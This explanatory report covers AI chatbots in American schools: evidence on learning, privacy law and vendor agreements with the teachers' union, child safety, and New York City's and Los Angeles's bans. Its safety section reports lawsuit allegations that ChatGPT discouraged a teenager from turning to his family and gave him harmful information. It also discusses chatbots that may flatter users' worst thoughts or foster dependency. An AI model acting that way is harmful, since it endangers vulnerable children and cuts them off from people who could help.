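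Evidence on lasting effects is also thin. Several experiments tested students on the same day or a week later. Even in the two-year Tennessee trial, the first year's gains were too small for researchers to tell whether they lasted through the summer. Nobody has yet followed pupils who had a chatbot throughout school to see how well they write, calculate or judge an argument without one. The Stanford review also finds little good research on how AI affects children's social and emotional development.

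A few longer-term results are not yet available. Oreopoulos and Low still have to add pupils' scores on Tennessee's state maths exam, one of the two main measures they named in advance. Estonia's full study is also still to come.

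## Children's data and safety: what the contracts and laws require

Pupils may tell a chatbot things they would never put in an essay. In the United States, what happens to those messages depends mostly on the school's contract with the supplier, because there is little federal law on AI. In autumn 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic signed agreements with the AFT, the teachers' union whose training academy they help to fund. The agreements offer districts firmer terms than federal law requires. Few districts have adopted Microsoft's so far. Parents can't sue under it, and its rules on data are much stricter than its rules on what a chatbot may tell a child.

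### One pupil's message

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a school chatbot that she can't finish her history essay because her parents are separating. Her message goes to the supplier's servers with her school login, the time and some details of her device. The service usually saves both sides of the conversation. If it has a memory feature, it may also save a note about her parents and use it in later conversations. Some suppliers offer a version that keeps nothing after the session ends, which leaves the school with no record unless it makes its own.

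Conversations with a school's AI tools can be stored on servers in another country. Microsoft's agreement, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), limits storage to North America and the European Union. School administrators can often open the conversations, and in some products teachers can too. A few of the company's employees or contractors may read them while investigating abuse or a technical fault, as OpenAI's terms for teachers allow. Software may also scan them for signs of self-harm. For the main education editions, companies promise not to train models on the conversations.

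Microsoft's agreement gives it 180 days to remove a conversation from its active systems after the school deletes it, so one deleted on 15 January could remain until mid-July. Backup copies also have a 180-day limit, but the wording is unclear about whether that period starts at the same time or after the first one ends. A lawsuit can also prevent deletion. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer conversations that users had deleted, although the order didn't cover ChatGPT Edu.

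### What American law leaves to the contract

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, covers pupils' records at schools that receive federal education money, which includes nearly all public schools. Parents may see their child's records, and the school generally needs their permission to give out information that identifies the child. The school doesn't need permission to share records with a supplier that does a job for it, handles the records under its direct control and uses them only for that job. Suppliers of school chatbots mostly rely on this exception.

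A school uses the contract to show that it has that control. FERPA sets no deadline for deleting a conversation and no rule on where to store it. It also stops applying once a record contains nothing that could identify the pupil, so a company that trained a model on properly anonymised essays might not violate it. The Department of Education can withdraw federal money from a school that violates FERPA but has never done so, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that families can't sue under it. Many states have their own laws against selling pupils' data or using it to target advertising.

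The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998, applies directly to companies but covers only children under 13. A company needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects a child's personal information online. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, lets schools consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes.

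Even suppliers find these laws hard to apply to chatbots. Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026 and promised to follow FERPA. In August it clarified that teachers might still break the law if they upload pupils' work without further approval from the district, as Sparks (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*.

### How European rules differ

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data at any age, so a pupil doesn't lose its protection at 13. Every use of her data needs a legal basis. She or her parents can complain to a regulator or sue for compensation, and regulators can impose large fines. Schools still need a contract with the supplier, but the GDPR sets many of its terms.

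In January 2024 Denmark's data regulator ordered 53 municipalities to change how they used Google's school software, because they had no legal basis for giving Google pupils' data to improve its products. An American district can usually settle in its contract whether a company may use pupils' data this way. The EU's AI Act bans most software that infers pupils' emotions. It classes software that evaluates their learning as high-risk, which brings extra duties that are still being phased in.

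### What Microsoft agreed to

Microsoft's Brad Smith and the AFT's Randi Weingarten signed the agreement on 7 September 2026, after what the AFT called months of intense negotiations, and announced it two days later. Its terms became available to every American school district on 1 November, according to *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft* (Merod, 2026).

The agreement defines pupil data to include what pupils type, the chatbot's replies, anything the chatbot stores about them, their location and their patterns of behaviour. Microsoft may not use any of this to train, test or improve an AI model. The ban has no end date, and it applies even if names are removed or Microsoft collected the data before it signed. Microsoft also may not sell the data or use it for advertising.

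One exception allows Microsoft to process messages to detect self-harm, grooming, bullying, threats of violence and security attacks, and to improve the software that detects them. It may use only as much data as it needs. If the academy asks, Microsoft must give it a signed statement each year that nothing from this safety work has gone into its other models.

The rules are looser for telemetry, which is technical records of how people use a product, with identifying details removed. Microsoft may use telemetry to make "product improvements", but not to train generative models or build profiles of users. Records of which buttons pupils press are mostly harmless, but combining anonymous details can reveal who someone is. Sparks gives a hypothetical example in which three records together point to one child. A teacher uploads reading exercises for pupils with a particular type of dyslexia,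 a pupil with signs of the same condition writes about a family fight on holiday in Maine, and another teacher asks for help with a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip there.

Researchers have re-identified people in other kinds of anonymous data, but Sparks found no such research on pupils' data. The agreement also treats essays and prompts as protected data, so her example would occur only if Microsoft wrongly classed them as telemetry. An outside check of what Microsoft classes as telemetry would be useful.

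Several other clauses give schools more control:

- Microsoft may not log keystrokes, collect biometric data such as voice prints, or build long-term profiles of pupils unless the district approves in writing. Two of its public-speaking tools are exempt.
- A pupil must be able to see, erase and switch off anything the chatbot remembers about her.
- Features that act for a pupil outside Microsoft's systems, such as by sending a message, stay off until an administrator enables them.
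- Districts must get notice of new features that collect more data, and be able to turn them off.

Another clause requires Microsoft to fund an independent, peer-reviewed study of how well AI products in schools work for different groups of pupils. It is due within 12 months, and Microsoft can't choose the researchers or edit their findings. The study will cover fairness and accessibility, but not whether pupils learn more.

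### Which products count

The agreement covers generative AI products "primarily designed and marketed" for pupils, teachers and school administrators. It excludes general-purpose search, productivity and workplace-assistance products, even if schools license them.

Microsoft's Study and Learn Agent appears to qualify. Copilot Chat may not, because Microsoft describes it as "your everyday AI assistant" and offers it to businesses as well as students. If her school permits it, the 14-year-old can leave the study setting for ordinary Copilot, and she might then lose the agreement's protection. She would still have the data protection that comes with her school login. Before relying on the agreement, a district should ask Microsoft for a written list of the products it covers.

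### Who can enforce it

*Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Smith said the protections would take effect for every district on 1 November, even if the district did nothing. Under the agreement, however, they apply to a customer that "has opted in", and Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* describes them as terms that districts can add to their contracts. A district that wants to rely on the protections should get them in writing.

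A Microsoft executive told Keierleber in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that about two dozen districts had expressed interest in opting in to the terms by 2 December. The United States has roughly 13,000 districts. The terms had been available for only a month, but an opt-in system will probably miss many small districts that have no lawyer or privacy officer.

Once the terms are in its contract, a district can cancel if Microsoft seriously violates them and doesn't fix the problem, and can seek damages. Microsoft must report a data breach within 72 hours. The academy can also enforce the agreement, ask a court for an urgent order, or publicly remove Microsoft from the list of companies that meet the standard. Before removing Microsoft, the academy must consult it and allow a "reasonable" time to fix the problem, with no fixed limit.

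Parents and pupils get no right to sue under the agreement. A parent who thinks Microsoft has broken it has to persuade the district or the academy to act, or find a law to sue under instead. The union has protected itself better, since Microsoft promises to defend it and the academy if a district or user sues them over a Microsoft product.

The agreement lasts two years, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice. The bans on selling pupils' data and training models on it continue indefinitely. It is less clear how long the duty to report breaches lasts after a contract ends, because one clause keeps it in force for as long as Microsoft holds the data, while another ends it after two years at most. Microsoft doesn't expect to obtain one of the required certificates, for managing AI systems, until the end of 2027.

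### What critics say it leaves out

Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, a non-profit that campaigns against marketing to children, praised the limits on data but said the agreement avoids the question of whether pupils should use AI in school at all. He also objected that schools would have to enforce the agreement themselves, and that children would go home and keep using the same companies' products with less protection (Verghese, 2026, *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft*). He wants laws that state attorneys general and families can enforce. Fairplay has called for a five-year pause on generative AI in schools.

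Golin's point about enforcement is convincing, because a district that has built its lessons around Microsoft's software will be reluctant to cancel over a late deletion, and may never find out about one. He went too far in saying that there is "no evidence" that AI products are effective teaching tools for children, since the trial in Sierra Leone had found a gain three months earlier. But he is right that good data terms don't make a tool educational, and he told ABC News that he feared schools would confuse the two (*Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*, 2026).

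Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the city's restrictions, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they did too little about children's well-being and learning. Mulgrew, of the union's New York branch, still supports the city's ban for younger pupils, and Weingarten wants the standards written into law.

The agreement gave Microsoft 90 days to provide families with a plain-language guide to its school AI tools. Microsoft published the guide on 2 December, four days before the deadline.

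### Anthropic signs, Google doesn't answer

Anthropic's agreement took effect on 10 November. It lets schools control how long Anthropic keeps data and when the company deletes it, according to Modan (2026) in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*. The National Academy for AI Instruction used the same definitions, training ban and two-year term in this agreement as in Microsoft's. AFT says the standards are now enforceable in thousands of schools.

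The unions say this agreement applies automatically to districts that already have a Claude for Teachers contract (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools*, 2026). That would be a considerable advantage over Microsoft's opt-in terms.

Anthropic limits Claude for Teachers to adult educators, but teachers can still enter students' data. Anthropic has suggested that they supply class lists, attendance records and diagnostic results to help plan lessons, according to MeriTalk SLG's *Anthropic launches AI platform for K-12 teachers*. A critic published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, said Anthropic was "playing with fire".

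The risk depends partly on which account the teacher uses. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*, a district that signs up holds the privacy agreement and manages the accounts. A teacher who signs up alone gets Anthropic's school terms, including the promise not to train on her conversations, but the union's standards may have no district contract to apply to. If she uses ordinary Claude, Anthropic applies its consumer terms.

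OpenAI said in September that it was discussing a similar agreement with the AFT, but it had apparently not signed one by early December. OpenAI already promises not to train on conversations in its school editions, so signing would mainly add outside enforcement and rules on matters such as memory and companion features.

Google matters most because it is the largest supplier of technology to American schools. Weingarten contacted the company before the September announcement, hoping it would join, but Google didn't tell reporters whether it would offer similar protections.

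At the start of December, 39 Democrats in Congress asked federal regulators to investigate Google's plan to withdraw Search from schools that refuse its AI features. Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) reports that they raised both competition law and pupils' safety.

### Safety is a separate problem

A company could keep the 14-year-old's message private and its chatbot could still send her a dangerous reply. It might miss signs that she is in danger, agree with her worst thoughts about herself, or become so easy to confide in that she stops talking to people. It could also help, since it may be the only thing available to respond late at night, and it can direct her to a crisis line.

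The best-known deaths involved consumer products. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after growing attached to a character on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented personalities. His mother sued the company and Google, and they agreed to settle in January 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in their lawsuit that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family, and gave him harmful information. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help.

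These cases can't show how often chatbots contribute to a death, because some teenagers already in distress will turn to whatever is available. But if the Raines' account is right, a general chatbot can become a companion even if no one designed it to be one.

Microsoft's agreement only partly deals with this. It bans features that are "designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency", that simulate friendship, or that keep pupils engaged for longer than the task requires. That would rule out a character like the one Setzer talked to, but it might not stop an ordinary assistant from gradually becoming a confidant. Microsoft must also "evaluate" its protections against content about suicide, abuse and violence, but the agreement sets no minimum standard for them to meet.

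Safety can also conflict with privacy, because software can detect a pupil in danger only by reading her messages. Suppose that in a district of 100,000 pupils, 100 write something in a month that signals real danger. Software that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other pupils would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Counsellors would have to read more than ten private conversations for each pupil in danger they found. The agreement lets each district decide who sees such warnings and what happens next.

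### The new chatbot laws and the lawsuits

States have acted faster than Congress. California's first law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, required protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular reminders to children that they are talking to a machine. It also allowed people to sue if they were harmed. California passed further laws on chatbots and children in September 2026. On 28 October, the Associated Press's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported that New York was adopting broader restrictions on how companion chatbots behave.

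Whether such laws protect a pupil at school depends on how they define a companion chatbot. California's 2025 law covered chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempted some that people use only for work such as analysing documents. That definition would probably exclude a maths tutor that keeps no memory between sessions, but it could include a general assistant with a memory and a warm tone, even on a school account. Florida's classroom rule is more direct, because it bans AI that simulates friendship in any tool a school gives its pupils.

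| Measure | Does it reach school chatbots? |
|---|---|
| FERPA | Yes, mainly through the school's contract |
| COPPA | Yes, for children under 13 |
| Microsoft's agreement | Yes, for education products in districts that adopt it |
| Anthropic's agreement | Yes, but the product is only for staff |
| California and New York companion laws | Only if the product counts as a companion |
| Florida's classroom rule | Yes |
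| Eight states' suit against OpenAI | Not directly, though it could change the underlying model |
| Parents' suit against Google | Yes |

Eight states have also sued OpenAI, and a court order or settlement could make the company change how its models respond to children. The suit doesn't set rules for schools, but pupils with school accounts might benefit from such a change because the consumer and school versions of ChatGPT can share a model.

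In a separate suit against Google, parents from eight states asked a court on 1 December to order the company to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products, according to the Associated Press's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). If the court grants the order, even schools that want Gemini, such as Miami-Dade's, could lose it.

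## New York City's ban and the wider backlash

On 2 September 2026, New York City, the largest school district in the United States, barred most of its pupils from using generative AI at school for at least a year. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children from preschool through eighth grade, when pupils are 13 or 14. Los Angeles announced a ban for every grade later the same day. Parents' campaigns seem to have influenced both decisions more than any finding about learning did, and there is still no direct evidence that such bans improve results.

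### What the city decided

The ban covers about two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). These are the main rules for the 2026–27 school year, most of them set out in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*:

- Through eighth grade, schools may not use any software with student-facing generative AI.
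- High-school pupils must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases and its risks. They can use AI tools under a teacher's supervision in career courses, and some can join one of five pilots.
- No pupil of any age may use a companion chatbot, the kind that offers emotional support.
- Teachers may plan lessons with AI, but may not use it to grade work, monitor behaviour, or decide who moves up a grade or graduates.
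- Children up to second grade get no individual screen time. The city recommends a daily limit of half an hour from third to fifth grade, and 45 minutes in middle school.

The rules don't apply to technology that a disabled pupil's official support plan requires. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, gave the example of eye-tracking software, which some pupils with severe cerebral palsy use to write whole papers. Pupils still learning English can use an app that translates between them and their teachers. Tests, e-books and coding lessons don't count towards the screen limits.

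The pilots can include at most 50,000 pupils, about 17% of those in high school, and five classes in any one school.

| Pilot | What pupils do | Expected use per week |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Analyse texts and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes |
| Edia | Get step-by-step maths coaching and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos the teacher has chosen | 20 to 40 minutes |
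| Playlab | Use apps built for one assignment and check AI output for bias | 45 minutes, for two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design AI projects that address a local problem | One class period |

Mayor Zohran Mamdani said none of these programs are chatbots, but *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that some include chatbots that help with reading, maths and grammar. Mamdani probably meant general-purpose chatbots, since he then named ChatGPT and Claude, but parents could easily have thought he meant chatbots of any kind.

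### How parents changed the policy

New York had previously blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, but by May of that year the chancellor at the time was ready to "embrace" it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

The campaign for a longer pause began in autumn 2025, when parents, teachers and pupils launched the AI Moratorium Coalition. Haimson's petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, was first addressed to Mamdani when he was mayor-elect. It asked the city to sign no new contracts for products that use AI and to pause tools pupils already used, including those built into reading and maths courses.

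On 24 March 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) released much more permissive guidance. It sorted uses of AI into traffic-light categories, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026). Using AI to decide grades, discipline or special-education plans was red, and using it to plan lessons was green. Pupils' own use was yellow, which left each teacher to decide when it was acceptable. News 12 reported that parents and staff had until 8 May to comment.

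The March guidance limited what teachers could do, and those limits are still in force. But it set few firm limits on pupils, although the parents were asking for them. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, a commentary from the civic-technology group BetaNYC, goes too far in saying that the guidance "restricted nothing".

In April, protesters delivered a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall. According to Bamberger, in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*, they wanted the mayor to break with his schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels. New York's mayor controls the school system, so the campaigners had to persuade one politician rather than an elected board.

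By June, 29 of the City Council's 51 members had signed a letter asking for a pause, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). They objected that the guidance didn't address the risks to pupils' learning, basic skills and mental health, ArcaMax reported. Samuels admitted that the city had "missed the mark", and also shelved a plan for its first AI-focused high school. In July the city paused schools' software purchases.

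When a reporter asked about the change, Mamdani said the city had meant the March guidance to start a conversation. That account is generous, since officials had planned to issue the final version in June. Kelly Clancy, who founded the group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, says the ban exists because parents spoke out, and the order of events supports her claim.

### An unnamed list of 38 products

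The city announced the ban eight days before term began and left a lot for schools to work out. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that officials had little hard data on how much AI the city's 1,600 schools were using and refused to release the results of a survey on it. They said they would disable the AI features of 38 products but did not publish the list.

Brady named two suppliers whose AI the city would turn off, the publisher HMH and the maker of Amira, a digital reading tutor that 222 schools used. Amira's maker said it had asked the Education Department how the policy would affect the product. HMH said its elementary reading course had no student-facing AI to turn off.

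Brady didn't say directly whether the city would disable Gemini, which comes loaded on many pupils' Chromebooks. K-12 Dive reported that the moratorium coalition believed the city would.

It was also unclear who would enforce the rules. Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow them, and officials described no penalty for schools that break them. Michael Mulgrew, the president of the city's teachers' union, wanted the city to "start at the source" by demanding more from suppliers, so that teachers would not have to find out afterwards whether their software complied. The city did add a check by having its technology, legal and contracts staff review even requests for software under $25,000, which principals had been able to buy directly.

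Pupils who use AI to cheat face the same consequences as those who plagiarize, from a meeting with their parents to suspension. But teachers say such cheating is hard to prove, and the policy gives them little help in proving it. Samuels promised to work with schools on better ways to detect it.

Samuels acknowledged that pupils might have access to more AI tools than the 38 on the list, because companies add AI features when they update software that schools have already approved. Victor Lee, a Stanford professor who studies AI in education, told Education Week that turning off generative AI across whole schools is very difficult and may be impossible.

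Chalkbeat obtained the list after more than a month of requests. Its *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026), published on 23 October, reports that the list includes widely used reading and maths courses, assessment tools and a chatbot that the Education Department had developed. Several companies said their products had no AI of the prohibited kind and that they didn't know why the city had flagged them. A handful had already switched off their AI features, and the city had cleared their products for use.

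Those few cases show that a large customer can get suppliers to change their products within weeks. The disputes suggest the city drew up the list in a hurry or from incomplete information. By early December, officials didn't appear to have published how many of the 38 products they had reached a decision on or how often schools had broken the rules.

New York City schools could soon lose Google Search through eighth grade. Google plans to withdraw Search from schools that refuse its built-in AI, and the city's ban, read literally, covers "all software that uses student-facing generative AI." To keep Search, the city would need a workaround, such as the filter that Los Angeles reportedly uses.

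### The case for waiting

Mamdani's main argument was that nobody has shown that AI helps young pupils. He said the only studies he had seen that found a benefit in elementary or middle school were sponsored by AI companies.

He is close to right. The Sierra Leone trial found a clear gain among pupils aged 13 and over, but Google ran it. In Tennessee, independent researchers found that middle-school pupils gained a little from maths software with an AI tutor, but they did not establish that the tutor caused the gain. In two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools, most children barely used it.

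The case for a ban depends on what young children might lose as well as on the lack of proven benefit. Schools use plenty of materials that nobody has tested, so the lack of proof isn't enough by itself. Samuels said that a first-grader learns to sound out a word by struggling with it, getting it wrong and trying again. A child who misses that practice may find it hard to make up later, whereas a teenager can learn to use a chatbot fairly quickly. Mamdani compared using a chatbot to cooking, which a 16-year-old can learn safely and a six-year-old can't.

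Supporters also don't want to wait for proof of harm. Jabari Brisport, a state senator and former maths teacher, said New York had more than a decade of research on phones and social media before it banned phones in schools, and he was glad the city had acted sooner on AI. If chatbots do prove harmful, a wait that long would expose some children to them for most of their schooling.

Lincoln Restler, a council member, said he had received dozens of complaints from parents who were angry that their children were learning to read by talking to an AI program. Many parents felt relieved when term began, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC back to school* (2026).

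Some campaigners think the city should have gone further. Clancy said the pilots would make high-school pupils "guinea pigs for big tech". Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the moratorium coalition, argued that teenagers need protection too because even adults use chatbots as free therapy. The ban on companion chatbots partly addresses her concern at school, but not at home, where teenagers are more likely to use them.

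### The case against the ban

Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise, called the policy a "knee-jerk reaction". He argued that middle- and upper-income children will learn to use AI anyway and that poor children will suffer (Klein 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*).

Children probably differ more in the adult help they get than in their access to AI, because basic versions of the main chatbots are free. A child whose parents use AI at work may have someone to explain why an answer is wrong, while other children may have only school to teach them this. The objection is serious for 13-year-olds but much weaker for first graders, who can learn about AI later without falling far behind.

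The city could answer much of this objection and keep the ban by teaching younger pupils about AI without having them use it. The Emirates already does this from kindergarten. New York's compulsory AI lessons start in ninth grade. One council member quoted in the mayor's press release praised "age-appropriate AI literacy in K–8", but the policy doesn't describe any.

The ban also does little about unsupervised use at home, where pupils can most easily have a chatbot do their work. Samuels said the policy would start conversations between schools and parents, as the phone ban had. That may help in some families, but a 12-year-old with an essay due can still open ChatGPT on a phone, and the ban stops teachers from using a school version in class to show her how to use it better.

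Richard Buery, who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, objected to losing tools that he said already help teachers give pupils faster feedback and produce lessons for parents to do with their children at home. He described the ban as having no exceptions, but teachers can still use AI to write lessons. He is right about feedback, though, because pupils can no longer get it from a generative tool and teachers may not grade with one.

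### How far the restrictions have spread

The Los Angeles school district has barred its about 378,000 pupils from using generative AI on district devices this school year. Senior administrators made the decision. Members of the elected school board learned of it at a committee meeting, as did parents who had come to demand a moratorium, according to Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. Nick Melvoin, a board member, didn't oppose the moratorium but was uncomfortable that the board had never voted on it.

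The Los Angeles administrators said they were acting in the spirit of the board's unanimous vote in June to limit screen time. But limiting screens is different from limiting AI, since a pupil can type an essay on a laptop without AI or fill in a paper worksheet that her teacher generated with ChatGPT. Much of the backlash is about devices, and some of the laws that people cite as restrictions on AI hardly concern it.

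| Place | Limits on | Terms | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | AI | No student-facing generative AI through eighth grade, limited use in high school | 2026–27 school year |
| New York City | Screens | No individual use through second grade, recommended daily limits through eighth | 2026–27 school year |
| Los Angeles | AI | No generative AI for any pupil on district devices | 2026–27 school year |
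| Los Angeles | Screens | None before second grade, then more time as pupils get older | Board vote in June 2026 |
| Utah | AI | Schools may not use it to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about learning | Law passed in 2026 |
| Utah | Screens | Substantial limits, mainly in early elementary grades | Law passed in 2026 |
| Iowa | Screens | 60 minutes a day for elementary pupils | In place by September 2026 |
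| California | Devices | Parents may opt their children out of school laptops | In place by September 2026 |

New York's screen policy sets a firm rule only for the youngest children. Clancy called the limits for older ones "easily ignored recommendations". The Los Angeles AI ban is also limited, because it doesn't cover pupils' own devices. The district can track what pupils do on those devices only if they log in with a school account.

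The movement crosses party lines. Klein points out that Mamdani, a democratic socialist, broadly agrees with Utah's Republican legislature. Seven states, some Republican and some Democratic, passed laws in 2026 on school devices and digital tools. The Trump administration is also divided. The president's April 2025 order called for AI throughout schooling, but in May 2026 the Office of the Surgeon General recommended that schools limit screen time.

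More restrictions may follow. In Chicago, school board candidates have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium on generative AI, Axios reported. The Australian state of Victoria and Spain's Madrid region have limited device use in schools. Most American districts still have not banned pupils from using AI, and at least 37 states have guidance on it for schools, according to ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026).

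Randi Weingarten's change of position shows how quickly opinion has moved. By May 2026, less than a year after her union accepted AI companies' money for its teacher-training academy, she wanted elementary schools to keep AI away from pupils. Mamdani said she issued a statement supporting New York's ban the morning he announced it, although the ban also covers middle schools.

Her two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the union's academy teaches adults to use AI, and her objection is to young children using it. New York's policy makes roughly the same distinction. But the companies that pay for the academy also want pupils to use their products, and she now opposes them on that.

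### What a year without AI can show

No study appears to have measured whether banning AI across a school district improves students' results. The bans in New York and Los Angeles had been in force for only about three months by early December, and nobody seems to have evaluated the short-lived bans of 2023.

The experiments on chatbots give some indirect support for limits. High-school pupils in Turkey who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later test, so keeping chatbots out of lessons could protect learning. But a ban at school won't do much for pupils who copy answers at home. The Tennessee results suggest that middle-school pupils would lose little if a school kept its maths software but switched off the AI tutor. New York is trying to do this with many of its products.

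Peru's laptops didn't detectably raise test scores, which suggests that limiting screens by taking laptops away might not change much either. But Peru's laptops were mostly offline, so they couldn't distract pupils with online videos and games the way a Chromebook can.

New York will have trouble measuring the effects of its ban. All its younger pupils stopped using AI tools at the same time, so the city has no comparison group. Without the survey results, outsiders also can't tell how much pupils used the tools before the ban. If only a few schools used them heavily, test scores would hardly change even if the ban worked well.

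The city could learn more from the high-school pilots. Any high school can apply, and officials choose case by case, so the schools that take part will probably be the most eager and best prepared, as they were in El Salvador. If more schools apply than the city has room for, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the selected schools with the others at the end of the year. The city says only that it is developing a "limited evaluation plan".

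The Technology in Schools Coalition, a group of parents, pupils, teachers, officials and experts, will report in April 2027. State test results usually come out well after April, so the coalition will probably have to rely mostly on what schools and families tell it.

The ban applies only to the 2026–27 school year. Mamdani told reporters at the launch that the city would extend or amend it depending on what it finds (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). The campaigners' coalition had asked for a two-year ban and wants the next policy to cover high schools more fully. New York dropped its first ChatGPT ban after about four months, but Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if the city tries to lift this one.
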